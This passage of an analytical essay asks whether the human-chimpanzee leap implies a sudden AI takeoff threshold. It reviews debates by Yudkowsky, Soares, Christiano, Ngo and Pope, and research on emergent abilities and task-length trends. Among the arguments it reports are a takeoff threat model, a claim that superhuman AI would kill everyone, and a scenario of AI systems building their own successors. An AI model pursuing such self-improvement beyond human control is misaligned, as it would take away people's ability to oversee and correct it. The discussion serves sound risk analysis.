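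Songbirds learn their songs from others, combine separate elements and pass on local traditions. When zebra finches raised in isolation sang their harsh, abnormal songs to young birds, and those birds passed them on in turn, the songs became normal within a few generations. But songbirds don't use their songs to describe the world. Defenders of the multi-factor hypothesis would have to say which ability songbirds are missing and how much of it they would need.

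Supplying the missing ability and seeing what happens is more informative. Arnon and colleagues describe an experiment that comes close to this. Baboons don't normally copy one another's signals, so researchers rewarded them for reproducing random visual patterns, then gave each baboon's attempt to the next baboon to copy. Over many rounds, the patterns became more orderly. The baboons evidently had the mental abilities to produce structure once copying was rewarded. But the researchers also arranged who learned from whom, and orderly patterns fall far short of a language.

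Experiments of this kind could also tell us how abilities combine. Suppose that an animal has two abilities at 0.2 and that training can raise either of them to 0.8. The models then predict different results:

| How the abilities combine | Neither trained | One trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Product | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Weakest ability | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

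If the abilities add, the benefit of training both is the sum of the two separate benefits. If they multiply, the benefit is two and a half times that sum. If the weakest ability sets the limit, training only one achieves nothing. Gabora and Smith made the same comparison with their simulated agents, and it is easier to make with AI models, whose component skills researchers can often measure separately.

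Feedback would take longer to detect. Researchers would have to train one generation to copy or teach, stop the training and the rewards, and follow the group's later generations. If the new skills kept improving, the feedback would be strong enough to sustain itself. If they slowly disappeared, the feedback would be too weak to make up for the skills being lost, even if the animals had learned a lot from one another in the meantime.

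## Does the human case imply a sharp threshold for AI?

AI developers also improve abilities piecemeal and make their systems bigger, so whatever set hominins on a new course might do the same to machines. Takeoff is the period in which AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people who expect it to be fast often cite chimpanzees and humans as evidence. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, discusses the comparison at length, and *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, which he wrote with Soares, gives a shorter version. Put together, the argument is roughly this:

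1. The biological changes that separate humans from chimpanzees were modest, and they came in small steps.
2. Their effects were enormous.
3. So at least one small improvement in hominins probably crossed a threshold.
4. If this can happen in brains, it can probably happen in AI.
5. Nobody knows which improvement was decisive in hominins.
6. So nobody knows how far AI is from a similar point, and smooth progress so far doesn't guarantee smooth progress later.

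The argument has two conclusions, that AI probably has thresholds and that we can't tell where they are. The two conclusions need separate support, because not knowing what happened in hominins doesn't by itself show that AI has thresholds.

The two versions describe the biological change differently. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that the human brain is three or four times larger. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that this "tells us very little", because most of the difference almost certainly lies in how the brain works. He argued that natural selection can change an organ's size quickly, so humans would have evolved much sooner if enlarging an early hominin's brain had been enough.

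AI developers have already increased model size by far more than the fourfold growth in hominin brains. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or about five fourfold increases in a row. If a fourfold increase was decisive in hominins, their brains must already have been close to a threshold or also have been improving in other ways.

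Yudkowsky argues for the second possibility. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy. If a mutation had let it do the same work with 19%, and more thinking brought little benefit, natural selection would have kept the energy saving and the brain would have shrunk. Hominin brains grew instead, so better design must have made extra brain tissue more worthwhile. This is a good reason to think that size and design reinforced each other, but as Yudkowsky acknowledges, we can infer little from it about how much ability each increase in size brought.

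### What Fermi knew

The claim that we can't locate the threshold is easier to assess alongside a case where someone located one in advance. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the critical point between the 56th and 57th layers. Before adding the last layer, his team put in rods that absorb neutrons. They then slowly pulled one out in stages. After each pull, the number of neutrons rose and levelled off. Before the final pull, Fermi correctly predicted that the number would keep rising.

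The multiplication factor was then 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was this slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released late. Yudkowsky points out that with the same factor but no late neutrons, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who had seen only the earlier readings, which always levelled off, would have had no reason to expect either result.

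AI researchers have no equivalent of Fermi's calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the next threshold might take only a model three or four times larger, or a new design and a decade of research. This is a fair description of the uncertainty, but uncertainty doesn't make a threshold imminent. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a threshold lies ahead and, if so, that it is equally likely to fall in any of the next ten tenfold increases in computing power. The chance of crossing it in the next increase is then 5%. That is high enough to justify precautions if the consequences could be catastrophic, but too low to expect that AI is about to take off.

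Yudkowsky and Soares also concede that the developments that transformed human life may not be thresholds for AI, because AI systems had some knowledge of language, science and industry from the start. They acknowledge that a fast takeoff isn't necessary for their claim that superhuman AI would kill everyone, which requires only that AI keeps improving until it surpasses us. They care about thresholds because a sudden jump would leave little time to react.

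The concession about language weakens the analogy considerably. Early hominins had to build a stock of knowledge before copying became very valuable, whereas a language model starts with a large body of human writing to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest other possible thresholds, including better long-term memory and continual learning, which is an AI system's ability to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after training. They also suggest that AI systems might build better AI systems, which would in turn build even better ones. That could well produce a threshold, but the human case is hardly evidence for it, since our ancestors could not redesign their own brains.

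### What was evolution selecting for?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential reply in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities make groups of humans powerful, but natural selection mostly acts on individuals, who gain little from passing knowledge to the next generation. Simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things could therefore have gone unused for millions of years. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so Christiano expects it to improve much more steadily.

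Christiano's idea of a slow takeoff is still very fast. He expects the world economy to double over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, several times the fastest rate the world economy has ever reached. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that he still saw about a one-third chance of a fast takeoff.

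Christiano adds that the more plausible his explanation is, the less the human case can tell us about intelligence. We can put this in numbers. Let *s* be the probability that a gap like the one between humans and chimpanzees would have appeared even without a sharp threshold, just because selection pressures changed. Even if a threshold would have made the gap certain, observing the gap multiplies the odds of a threshold by only 1/*s*. Someone who began at 20% would end up at

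- 71% if *s* is 0.1
- 33% if *s* is 0.5
- 22% if *s* is 0.9

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay in writing. Yudkowsky accused Christiano of arguing from ignorance, saying that Christiano pointed out that evolution differs from AI development and then assumed that smooth progress is the default. Yudkowsky thinks we can learn more than that from the human case, because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, yet humans became capable in a great many areas at once. Brains that evolved for chipping hand-axes and outwitting other people turned out to be good enough for nuclear engineering. He concludes that there must be places in the space of possible designs where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

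Yudkowsky is right that this is evidence about what is possible. But nuclear engineering came hundreds of thousands of years after the brain that could learn it, and most of what changed in between was accumulated knowledge, so humans did not become competent in every area at once. The brain did have to become capable of learning these areas, which may have taken one sharp change or many gradual ones. Yudkowsky also grants that the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when people are aiming for it.

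### Would developers miss something simple?

Christiano's reply assumes that developers won't overlook simple improvements for long. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines this assumption by asking whether simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and whether people will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to AI. He puts the probability of yes at 50% for the first question and 30% for the second, though he admits that both are hard to make precise.

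Ngo also estimates why other species lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching:

| Main explanation | Ngo's estimate |
|---|---|
| These skills are not very useful without near-human thinking and social skills | 40% |
| They would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour them | 45% |
| They are too complex to acquire without near-human thinking and social skills | 15% |

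Only the explanation he considers 45% likely clearly supports Christiano's view. The others imply that cultural skills become useful or learnable fairly abruptly once other abilities are good enough, and AI developers might see a similarly abrupt change.

Developers can overlook good ideas. Ngo gives the example of AI researchers dismissing neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about the limits of simple neural networks. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it. Christiano could answer that engineers in other fields overlook ideas too, yet sudden jumps in those technologies are rare.

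Ngo replies that AI differs from most technologies because computing power keeps getting cheaper. Suppose a new idea triples what a system can do with its computing power. The idea is worth an extra 20 units if researchers find it when systems have 10, but an extra 2,000 if they find it when systems have 1,000, so a later discovery causes a bigger jump. But if the idea only saves a fixed 20 units, hardly anyone will notice it by the time systems have 1,000. Ngo thinks AI used to be closer to the fixed-saving case and may now be closer to the tripling case, though he is very unsure.

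Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, objected that Ngo was asking the wrong questions. Shah argued that simple changes must have been available to our ancestors, or humans would hardly have evolved. He thinks what evolution was selecting for matters much more than how good it was at finding improvements. He gave the hypothetical example of someone who has studied a lot of physics and picks up abstract algebra very quickly once their research calls for it. Their skill at algebra would jump suddenly, but only because they had not been trying to learn it before. If developers keep choosing the more useful systems, Shah expects usefulness to improve steadily, even if developers are no better than evolution at finding improvements.

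Ngo and Shah disagree about a thought experiment of Ngo's. Suppose people bred monkeys by selecting those that seemed to be making the most progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah thinks the monkeys' progress would be much smoother than that of our ancestors, while Ngo leaned slightly towards thinking it would be about as abrupt. The test is useful because it removes the difference in selection, so any remaining jump would come from the abilities themselves. Nobody can run it with monkeys, but AI development is a rough substitute.

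Shah's objection to Ngo's question about animals seems right to us, but it doesn't refute another of Ngo's arguments. Developers can select only for what they can measure and train, and some important abilities may be hard to specify. They might train a system on tasks that are easy to score and hope that the skills carry over to everything else. A general ability could then appear as a side effect, as it may have in hominins. On the other hand, Ngo mentions that people can make up for an AI system's weaknesses, so it can be useful without being good at every part of a job. An animal has to be fairly good at everything it needs to survive, so a half-developed ability is less valuable to it.

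Ngo calls Christiano's reply plausible but far from fully convincing. The reply would have only a 15% chance of being right if it needed a yes to both of Ngo's questions and the answers were independent, but Ngo doesn't draw that conclusion. He says the exercise moved him only slightly towards a very fast takeoff, since it covers a small share of what matters.

### Learning that died with the learner

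In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope (2023) attributes the human acceleration more specifically to culture. Animals learn a great deal during their lives, but nearly all of it is lost when they die, and their offspring inherit only genes. Human culture removed this bottleneck by letting each generation pass on part of what it had learned.

Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second for 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while natural selection makes one. By this estimate, even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn enters the shared culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. So a great deal of learning was being lost each generation, and a fairly small change was enough to start preserving it.

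He argues that AI development has no comparable waste. Developers don't train millions of systems, delete them and keep only a slight change to the design. They put most of their computing power into training one large model. They do usually start each new model from scratch, but they also give it much more computing power than the last. Suppose each model gets ten times as much as its predecessor. All the earlier models together then used

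1/10 + 1/100 + 1/1,000 + … = 1/9

of what the new one uses. Even if developers could recover everything spent on the earlier models, they would gain only about 11%.

This is the best reply because it names a mechanism that we can check for in AI. But it depends on the communication hypothesis. If abstract thought had to improve before there was much worth passing on, the bottleneck was only part of what held hominins back. Pope's figure of 100,000 is also very rough, since an update in a brain and a generation of natural selection are different kinds of thing. And AI could have its own bottleneck after training. If a model solves a problem for one user and keeps no record of the solution, what it learned is lost, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies.

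Pope thinks a fast takeoff could still happen if AI systems came to contribute more to AI research than people do, or if they deliberately gathered new training data to improve in particular areas. He expects either to be less abrupt than the human case, and easier to study beforehand, because researchers can already experiment with early versions of both.

### Can the step be repeated?

The human leap might also have been a step that can happen only once. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), argues that humans went from no symbolic language to an advanced one, and from no cumulative technology to a great deal of it. Later improvements can extend these achievements but can't repeat the step from having none. For example, a future AI might predict the motion of the planets slightly better than we do, but that would be a much smaller advance than developing physics in the first place.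 Vinding adds that most of the change took place between early and modern humans, through culture, so we shouldn't expect a comparable result from improving one machine.

"Zero" is a slight exaggeration, since there is evidence of rudimentary cumulative culture in chimpanzees. A more serious problem is that the first step may not have been the largest. Yudkowsky considered this in 2013 and accepted that the more we credit communication and a large population for nuclear weapons, the less we can credit the individual brain. But he suggested that humans may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. People pass on skills slowly and imperfectly, while thousands of very capable AI systems might copy them from one another completely.

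He then argued the opposite, that going from no accumulation to a little might matter far more than going from a little to nearly perfect accumulation. Whether it does depends on how returns grow. In the simple chain of learners described earlier, raising the chance of a correct copy from 0 to 1% lengthens the average chain from 1 link to 1.01, while raising it from 1% to 99% lengthens it to 100, so nearly all the gain comes late. But if a small stock of shared knowledge is enough to discover most of what is useful, nearly all the gain comes early. Yudkowsky mentions the printing press as evidence for late gains, because it seems to have done more for civilisation than writing had, though much else was changing in the same centuries.

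Vinding also uses chess to argue that machines don't pass quickly through the human range. Computers took more than four decades to go from beating novices to beating the world champion, with about a million times more computing power by the end. Chess ratings measure how likely one player is to beat another. A novice has a rating of about 800, the highest human rating is 2,882, and by one estimate a perfect player would have about 3,600. On this scale, the best human is much closer to a perfect player than to a novice.

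This is good evidence that "human level" can be a wide range, but weaker evidence that there is little room above it, because two very strong players draw many of their games, which limits even a perfect player's rating. Most useful work has no equivalent of a draw. Vinding acknowledges that chess is a limited game and doesn't represent all abilities.

### Is generality all or nothing?

The arrival of generality itself would be a different one-time step. In Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder*, a "General Intelligence Theorem" guarantees that any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. This resembles the computer science result that a simple computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. If the same were true of real minds, there would be a sharp threshold, but humans would already have crossed it, and AI could not go beyond us by being more general.

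Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing. Some people can't learn linear algebra, however hard they try. An immortal person with endless paper could simulate the mathematician John von Neumann's brain by hand and still not understand what von Neumann understood. Yudkowsky therefore prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees.

Commenters on a post by Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI safety, disagreed about the same question. One thought that humans and other animals share the same general problem-solving methods and that language and culture explain the rest, in which case we would have no reason to assume that AI faces a threshold of generality. Another replied that if this were right, many more species should have at least the culture of early hominins, so some initial mental ability, perhaps along with favourable circumstances, must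 have started the cycle in humans. A third gave most of the credit to hands, which made intelligence more useful to our ancestors than it is to a dolphin.

The reply about other species is good, but it doesn't show that generality is all or nothing. The missing ingredient could be accurate copying, for instance, which animals can have to different degrees. Yudkowsky himself described AI systems in 2021 as having a shallow kind of generality, wider than a chimpanzee's in some ways but less deep. If shallow generality exists, there are intermediate cases, though a system could still gain a great deal by becoming deep as well as wide.

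### What we can infer from having made it

All these arguments rely on one example, and we are part of it. Yudkowsky notes that nobody can observe the absence of intelligence on planets where it doesn't evolve. This is an observer selection effect, in which the conditions for making an observation also influence what we observe.

The fact that our ancestors made the leap to general intelligence tells us little about how likely it was. Whether such a leap happens on half of all planets with animals or on one in a million, everyone who asks about it belongs to a species that made it. It may have needed an extraordinary coincidence of mutations that AI developers have no realistic chance of reproducing. Human evolution is therefore weak evidence that general intelligence isn't very hard to build.

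The steepness of the leap differs from its likelihood because a species could look back on either a gradual leap or a sudden one. Suppose gradual leaps produce ten such species for every one that a sudden leap produces. Then ten in eleven will find a gradual history when they study their past, and a species that finds a sudden one has learned something. Selection could still distort the evidence if, say, gradual leaps usually fail because the climate changes before they are complete. But explaining away evidence of steepness requires an assumption like this, whereas the selection effect on likelihood is automatic.

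We can partly avoid the problem by looking at other lineages. Whales, elephants, crows and parrots evolved large brains or flexible problem-solving separately from primates, and we would probably exist even if they had not. They suggest that fairly high intelligence can evolve without extraordinary luck. None of them has developed open-ended cumulative culture, which might mean that this step is much harder. But if one of them had done so long ago, its civilisation might have prevented ours, so the absence of an earlier case is weaker evidence of difficulty than it would otherwise be.

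Even if the human leap was steep, this makes it less certain that AI will show a similar one. Hominins may have crossed a real threshold by a route that developers are unlikely to find. Developers may also find an easier route, since they can change many parts of a design at once, whereas in evolution every intermediate animal had to survive.

### What each hypothesis implies

The hypotheses about hominins suggest different places for AI developers to look for a threshold. Not all of them require one, and a smooth rise in AI ability would not refute any of them as explanations of human history. The table covers the stronger claim that the same cause will produce a threshold in AI. It leaves out AI systems that improve AI systems, since none of the hypotheses address that.

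| Hypothesis | Where AI might have a threshold | Sign that it is near | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | Systems pass on what they learn faster than it is lost or becomes outdated | Skills discovered by one system last through several rounds of copying, and others improve on them | Systems share lasting skills accurately for a long time, but their joint progress doesn't speed up |
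| Abstraction | Systems form new concepts and reuse them to build further ones | A concept learned in one field helps in unrelated fields, even when the surface features change | Systems do this reliably, but each new field still takes as much training as before |
| Capacity | More size, memory or speed lets a system find rules that it previously had to do without | Larger versions of the same design start finding short rules where smaller ones memorise | Large increases in capacity bring only steady gains, or new abilities depend mainly on changes of design |
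| Multi-factor | The last weak ability becomes good enough for the whole system to work | A system does far better when people or other software supply the one ability it lacks | Developers fix the weakest ability, and only the tasks that test it directly improve |
| Something unrecognised | Unknown | None that anyone can name in advance | Nothing directly, though it becomes less plausible if a named hypothesis keeps predicting correctly |

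## Do AI abilities jump when several skills must combine?

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether AI models already show sudden gains. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which language models seemed to gain an ability abruptly as they grew. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no answers right, but scores rose sharply at 13 billion. Scores for Google's LaMDA rose in the same way at 68 billion.

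Another example was a test of what words mean in context. GPT-3 did no better than chance even at its largest size, and its developers suspected that its design or training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a broadly similar design, later did better than chance with 540 billion parameters. This looked much like the usual account of the human leap, in which a larger brain made of the same parts could do something new.

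### How a score can create a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others. If it earns a point only when the whole answer is right, its expected score is *p*⁵.

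| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of wrong digits | Chance of getting all five right |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls steadily, while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. The arithmetic is the same as for the five abilities that multiply, with digits in their place. A short test exaggerates the effect. On 100 questions, the model in the first row would score exactly zero 97% of the time, and the model in the second row would do so 36% of the time.

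Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with models from the GPT-3 family. When they counted wrong digits and symbols instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with size. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models got some sums right. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed cases in a large collection of tests relied on two all-or-nothing measures, exact match with the right answer and multiple choice. In multiple choice, a model's confidence in the right option can rise from 5% to 30% without improving its score if its confidence in a wrong option is still higher. LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice tests disappeared under a measure that gives credit for such progress.

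Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that exact matching could hide gradual gains, and they found a smoother measure that was already improving in small models. But they pointed out that this didn't explain why scores rose sharply when they did.

Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that a model's errors aren't independent, and they don't claim that every jump is an illusion. Somebody who needs a sum usually needs all five digits, so the jump in usefulness is real. But their argument makes the jump much less surprising, because a researcher who had tracked accuracy on single digits could have predicted it, much as Fermi calculated when his pile would become critical.

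### Lucky and unlucky training runs

Researchers still disagree about whether AI abilities improve suddenly. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), describes the improvements as abrupt and inherently unpredictable, while *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) says it is contested whether they are sudden. Newer experiments suggest that both sides overlooked the role of chance, because researchers usually train only one model of each size.

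Training starts from random parameter values, so two models with the same design and data can turn out differently. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 200 small models at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly failed. As size increased, the share of successful models rose gradually.

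Suppose a successful model scores 90%, a failed one scores zero, and the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%. The average score rises evenly from 9% to 81%. But a company that trains one model of each size might see scores of 0%, 0%, 90%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the third size had crossed a threshold.

The scoring did not produce these jumps, since the two groups remained distinct under a continuous measure. There was also a real minimum size. No single-layer model could do the longer sums, however wide it was, and highly successful models appeared suddenly at three layers. That minimum was well below the size at which most models succeeded, so a researcher who tested only one model per size would probably have misplaced the threshold.

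Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in a case that called for two skills. They reset the final part of a pretrained language model, Qwen2.5, to 80 different random starting points and trained it further on news articles and multiple-choice questions. To score well, a model had to know the subject and give its answer in the required format. When questions made up a tenth of the training data, some of the models with 0.5 billion parameters scored close to zero because they hadn't learned the format, though they may have known some of the answers. The others scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. All the models with 1.5 billion parameters scored about 25% or higher.

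A third experiment shows that a sudden change in performance can be for the worse. The models had to turn statements into questions, and their training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a shortcut based on word order. Models with three layers averaged about 70% on sentences where the two rules gave different answers. Most models with six layers scored 100%, but some scored zero because they had learned the shortcut and applied it consistently.

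### Shape, size and colour

In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) designed a small test of whether combining skills produces a jump. They trained a diffusion model, an image generator that turns random noise into pictures, to draw circles or triangles that were large or small and red or blue. The model saw only four of the eight possible combinations during training: a large red circle and three variants that each changed one property. It then had to draw the other four. The hardest was a small blue triangle, which differed in at least two properties from every combination the model had seen.

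The model learned rough shapes and sizes by its fourth pass through the training data, but it drew nearly everything in red, the most common colour, until about the tenth. By the twentieth it could draw blue versions of the easier new combinations. The small blue triangle appeared suddenly at around the fortieth pass, long after the model had learned shape and size, because it was slower to learn colour.

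Okawa and colleagues measured success with three automatic classifiers, one for each property. Progress looked smooth when they averaged the three results but sudden when they multiplied them. The jump is therefore partly an effect of the multiplication, but the pictures themselves show that the model learned colour late.

They also give a formula for how fast combined abilities should appear. If a model learns each of *n* separate skills with probability *p* per step, independently, and never forgets one, the probability that it has all of them after *t* steps is

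(1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*)^*n*

With *p* at 5%, the results for one skill and for a combination of five are:

| Steps | One skill | All five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 1% |
| 20 | 64% | 11% |
| 40 | 87% | 50% |
| 60 | 95% | 79% |

The combined ability starts later and rises more steeply, though still without a critical point. A combination of 50 skills reaches 50% after about 84 steps, only about twice as many as a combination of five needs. A model that keeps learning basic skills could therefore gain many combinations in a fairly short period.

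The assumption that models never forget is doubtful. Okawa and colleagues trained another model on a poorly chosen set of pictures, and when they later added some of the missing combinations, the model lost concepts it had already learned. They found some of the same patterns with photographs of faces, but warn against applying their results directly to large models.

### Supplying the missing part

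*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, ten of each size, at many points during training. In one task, the model saw a sequence of digits, then the same sequence with the last digit missing, and had to supply that digit. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but every model of the two largest sizes did. Larger models usually learned it sooner.

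The probability that a model gave to the right digit stayed very low for a long time, then jumped between one saved copy and the next. All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain this jump, because probability is a continuous measure. The jump came when several attention heads, the parts of a model that select which earlier text to draw on, learned useful patterns. The task required one head to select the previous digit and another to find what to copy.

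Baherwani and colleagues then took the copy of the model saved just before the leap and gave it the attention patterns from just after. This recovered most of the improvement, and replacing the patterns of more heads helped more, so the rest of the model was evidently almost ready before the leap. The experiment is a small version of the test suggested earlier for the multi-factor hypothesis, which was to supply the missing ability.

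They also created a task that required every part at once. Each output depended on three out of 16 binary digits, and was 0 if an even number of the three were 1s and 1 otherwise. The model had to discover which of the 560 possible sets of three mattered. If it found only two of the digits, it still did no better than a coin toss, however finely researchers measured its performance, because the third could always reverse the answer. The model's errors stayed level for long periods and then dropped abruptly. When the researchers steered its attention to the right digits, it learned smoothly and almost immediately.

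This threshold is real but very narrow. Most useful skills are probably less extreme, since a programmer who knows two of the three things a job requires can usually do some of it.

### Small errors in long tasks

A task can also combine one skill with itself many times. If a system completes each step with probability *p*, independently, and any error ruins the result, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. The length it completes half the time is

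ln(0.5)/ln(*p*)

This length is about 7 steps at 90% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Once errors are rare, halving the error rate doubles the length, as in the chain of learners described earlier. An improvement from 99% to 99.9% looks small on a test of single steps but allows tasks ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. The paper describes growth as sharp once accuracy passes 80%, but the formula doesn't change at that point, and the curve keeps getting steeper as accuracy rises.

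The researchers tested this idea with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word after another and had the models keep a running total of the numbers. Nearly all of the models got the first step right almost every time. A model with 99% accuracy at every step should have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake, but the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 steps.

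The model's accuracy fell as it went along. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of its earlier answers. With more wrong answers in the record, the model made more mistakes at step 100, so its errors were not independent. Larger models coped better with long records, but earlier wrong answers affected them just as much. Models trained to reason before answering were not affected, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

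The reasoning models also went much further when given all the words at once. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would have made one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude one in about 1,900. A test of single steps would hardly detect the difference between these accuracies, 99.99% and 99.95%. Both models date from 2025, and a model can add numbers in batches, so these figures are weak evidence of how long a newer system could work on a real project.

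Real projects also give a system chances to notice its mistakes. Suppose it makes an error in 1% of steps but catches and repairs 90% of those errors. Only 0.1% of steps then leave an unrepaired error, so the task length at which it succeeds half the time rises from 69 steps to 693. Better checking could therefore improve results on every long task at once, as strengthening the last weak ability does in the multi-factor hypothesis. The gain would still be gradual if checking improved gradually.

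### What the overall trends look like

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of tasks that models can complete, based on how long the tasks take a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it is expected to complete half the time. The estimates come from more than a hundred software tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts each task about eight times, and a fitted curve relates its success to the logarithm of the human time.

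Epoch AI, a research institute, publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It combines at least four scores per model from a pool of more than three dozen tests. As Globaia explains, the scale is arbitrary. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch updates the index.

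The table below compares time horizons from METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, with index scores from Epoch AI. The fourth column applies the long-task formula, counting each minute of human work as one step.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | Implied success per minute | Epoch index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 82% | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 98.9% | 141.8 |
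| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 99.7% | 150.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 99.8% | 150.0 |

From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon grew 61-fold while the index rose 24 points, or about four points for each doubling of the horizon. But Claude Opus 4.5 has a longer horizon than GPT-5 and the same index score, perhaps partly because METR tests only software work.

In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. In May it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. Because this limit comes from the test, we can't use it to judge whether progress beyond 16 hours is speeding up or slowing down. A model with a 16-hour horizon should fail half the tasks of that length, and many jobs are messier than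 METR's tasks, so the figure doesn't mean that the model can work unsupervised for 16 hours.

The growth rate depends on the period measured. METR's long-run estimate was a doubling about every seven months, or a little over threefold a year. Its January update estimated a doubling every 89 days since 2024, which would be about seventeenfold a year. A forum post, also called *METR Time Horizons*, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and predicts that it will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, a training method, takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for the stricter 80% horizon, or about sevenfold a year.

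The index has risen more evenly. Epoch AI reports a straight-line increase of 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Epoch's September 2026 page on GPT-6 Astra lists a score of 167. That is 17 points above GPT-5, which came out 13 months earlier, a rate of about 16 points a year.

### Smooth averages and sudden uses

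An index can rise steadily while horizons grow rapidly. Epoch AI uses the logarithm of METR's horizons when comparing them with other measures, because this turns repeated doublings into a roughly straight line.

A steadily rising average can also hide sudden changes. If 40 abilities each jumped from 0 to 100% on a different date, their average would rise by only 2.5 points each time, and its graph would look fairly smooth. So the index is weak evidence against thresholds in particular abilities.

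Steady progress can feel abrupt to someone deciding whether to use AI for a particular job. If a job has 300 steps and any uncorrected error ruins it, a system with 99% accuracy per step would succeed 5% of the time, and one with 99.9% accuracy would succeed 74% of the time. If error rates halve every four months, which is roughly what METR's trend implies under the simple formula, going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 13 months. The job would go from hardly worth attempting to mostly automated in that time, with no change in the underlying trend.

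Neither pattern is a threshold like the one proposed for humans. The human leap affected many unrelated activities, and the most plausible explanations involve something that builds on itself, such as shared know-how. Errors multiply within a single attempt at a long task, but completing one task doesn't make a model better at the next unless the model keeps what it learned or its work helps build its successor.

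If AI crossed a threshold like the human one, many different abilities should start to improve faster at about the same time. The closest match in these trends is a speed-up in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that its index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% in October 2024. This roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, so it came from a change of method that developers had worked towards. It also did not set off continuing acceleration. The estimate of the index's earlier rate is uncertain, because the index is much less reliable for models from before 2023.

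## How far do current AI systems have the abilities proposed for humans?

To learn which of the proposed human abilities AI systems now have, we need tests of one ability at a time. A steadily rising average isn't enough, because a high score on one test can make up for a low score on another. The best-known tests of abstraction are puzzles whose designers tried to make memorised facts useless.

### Finding hidden rules

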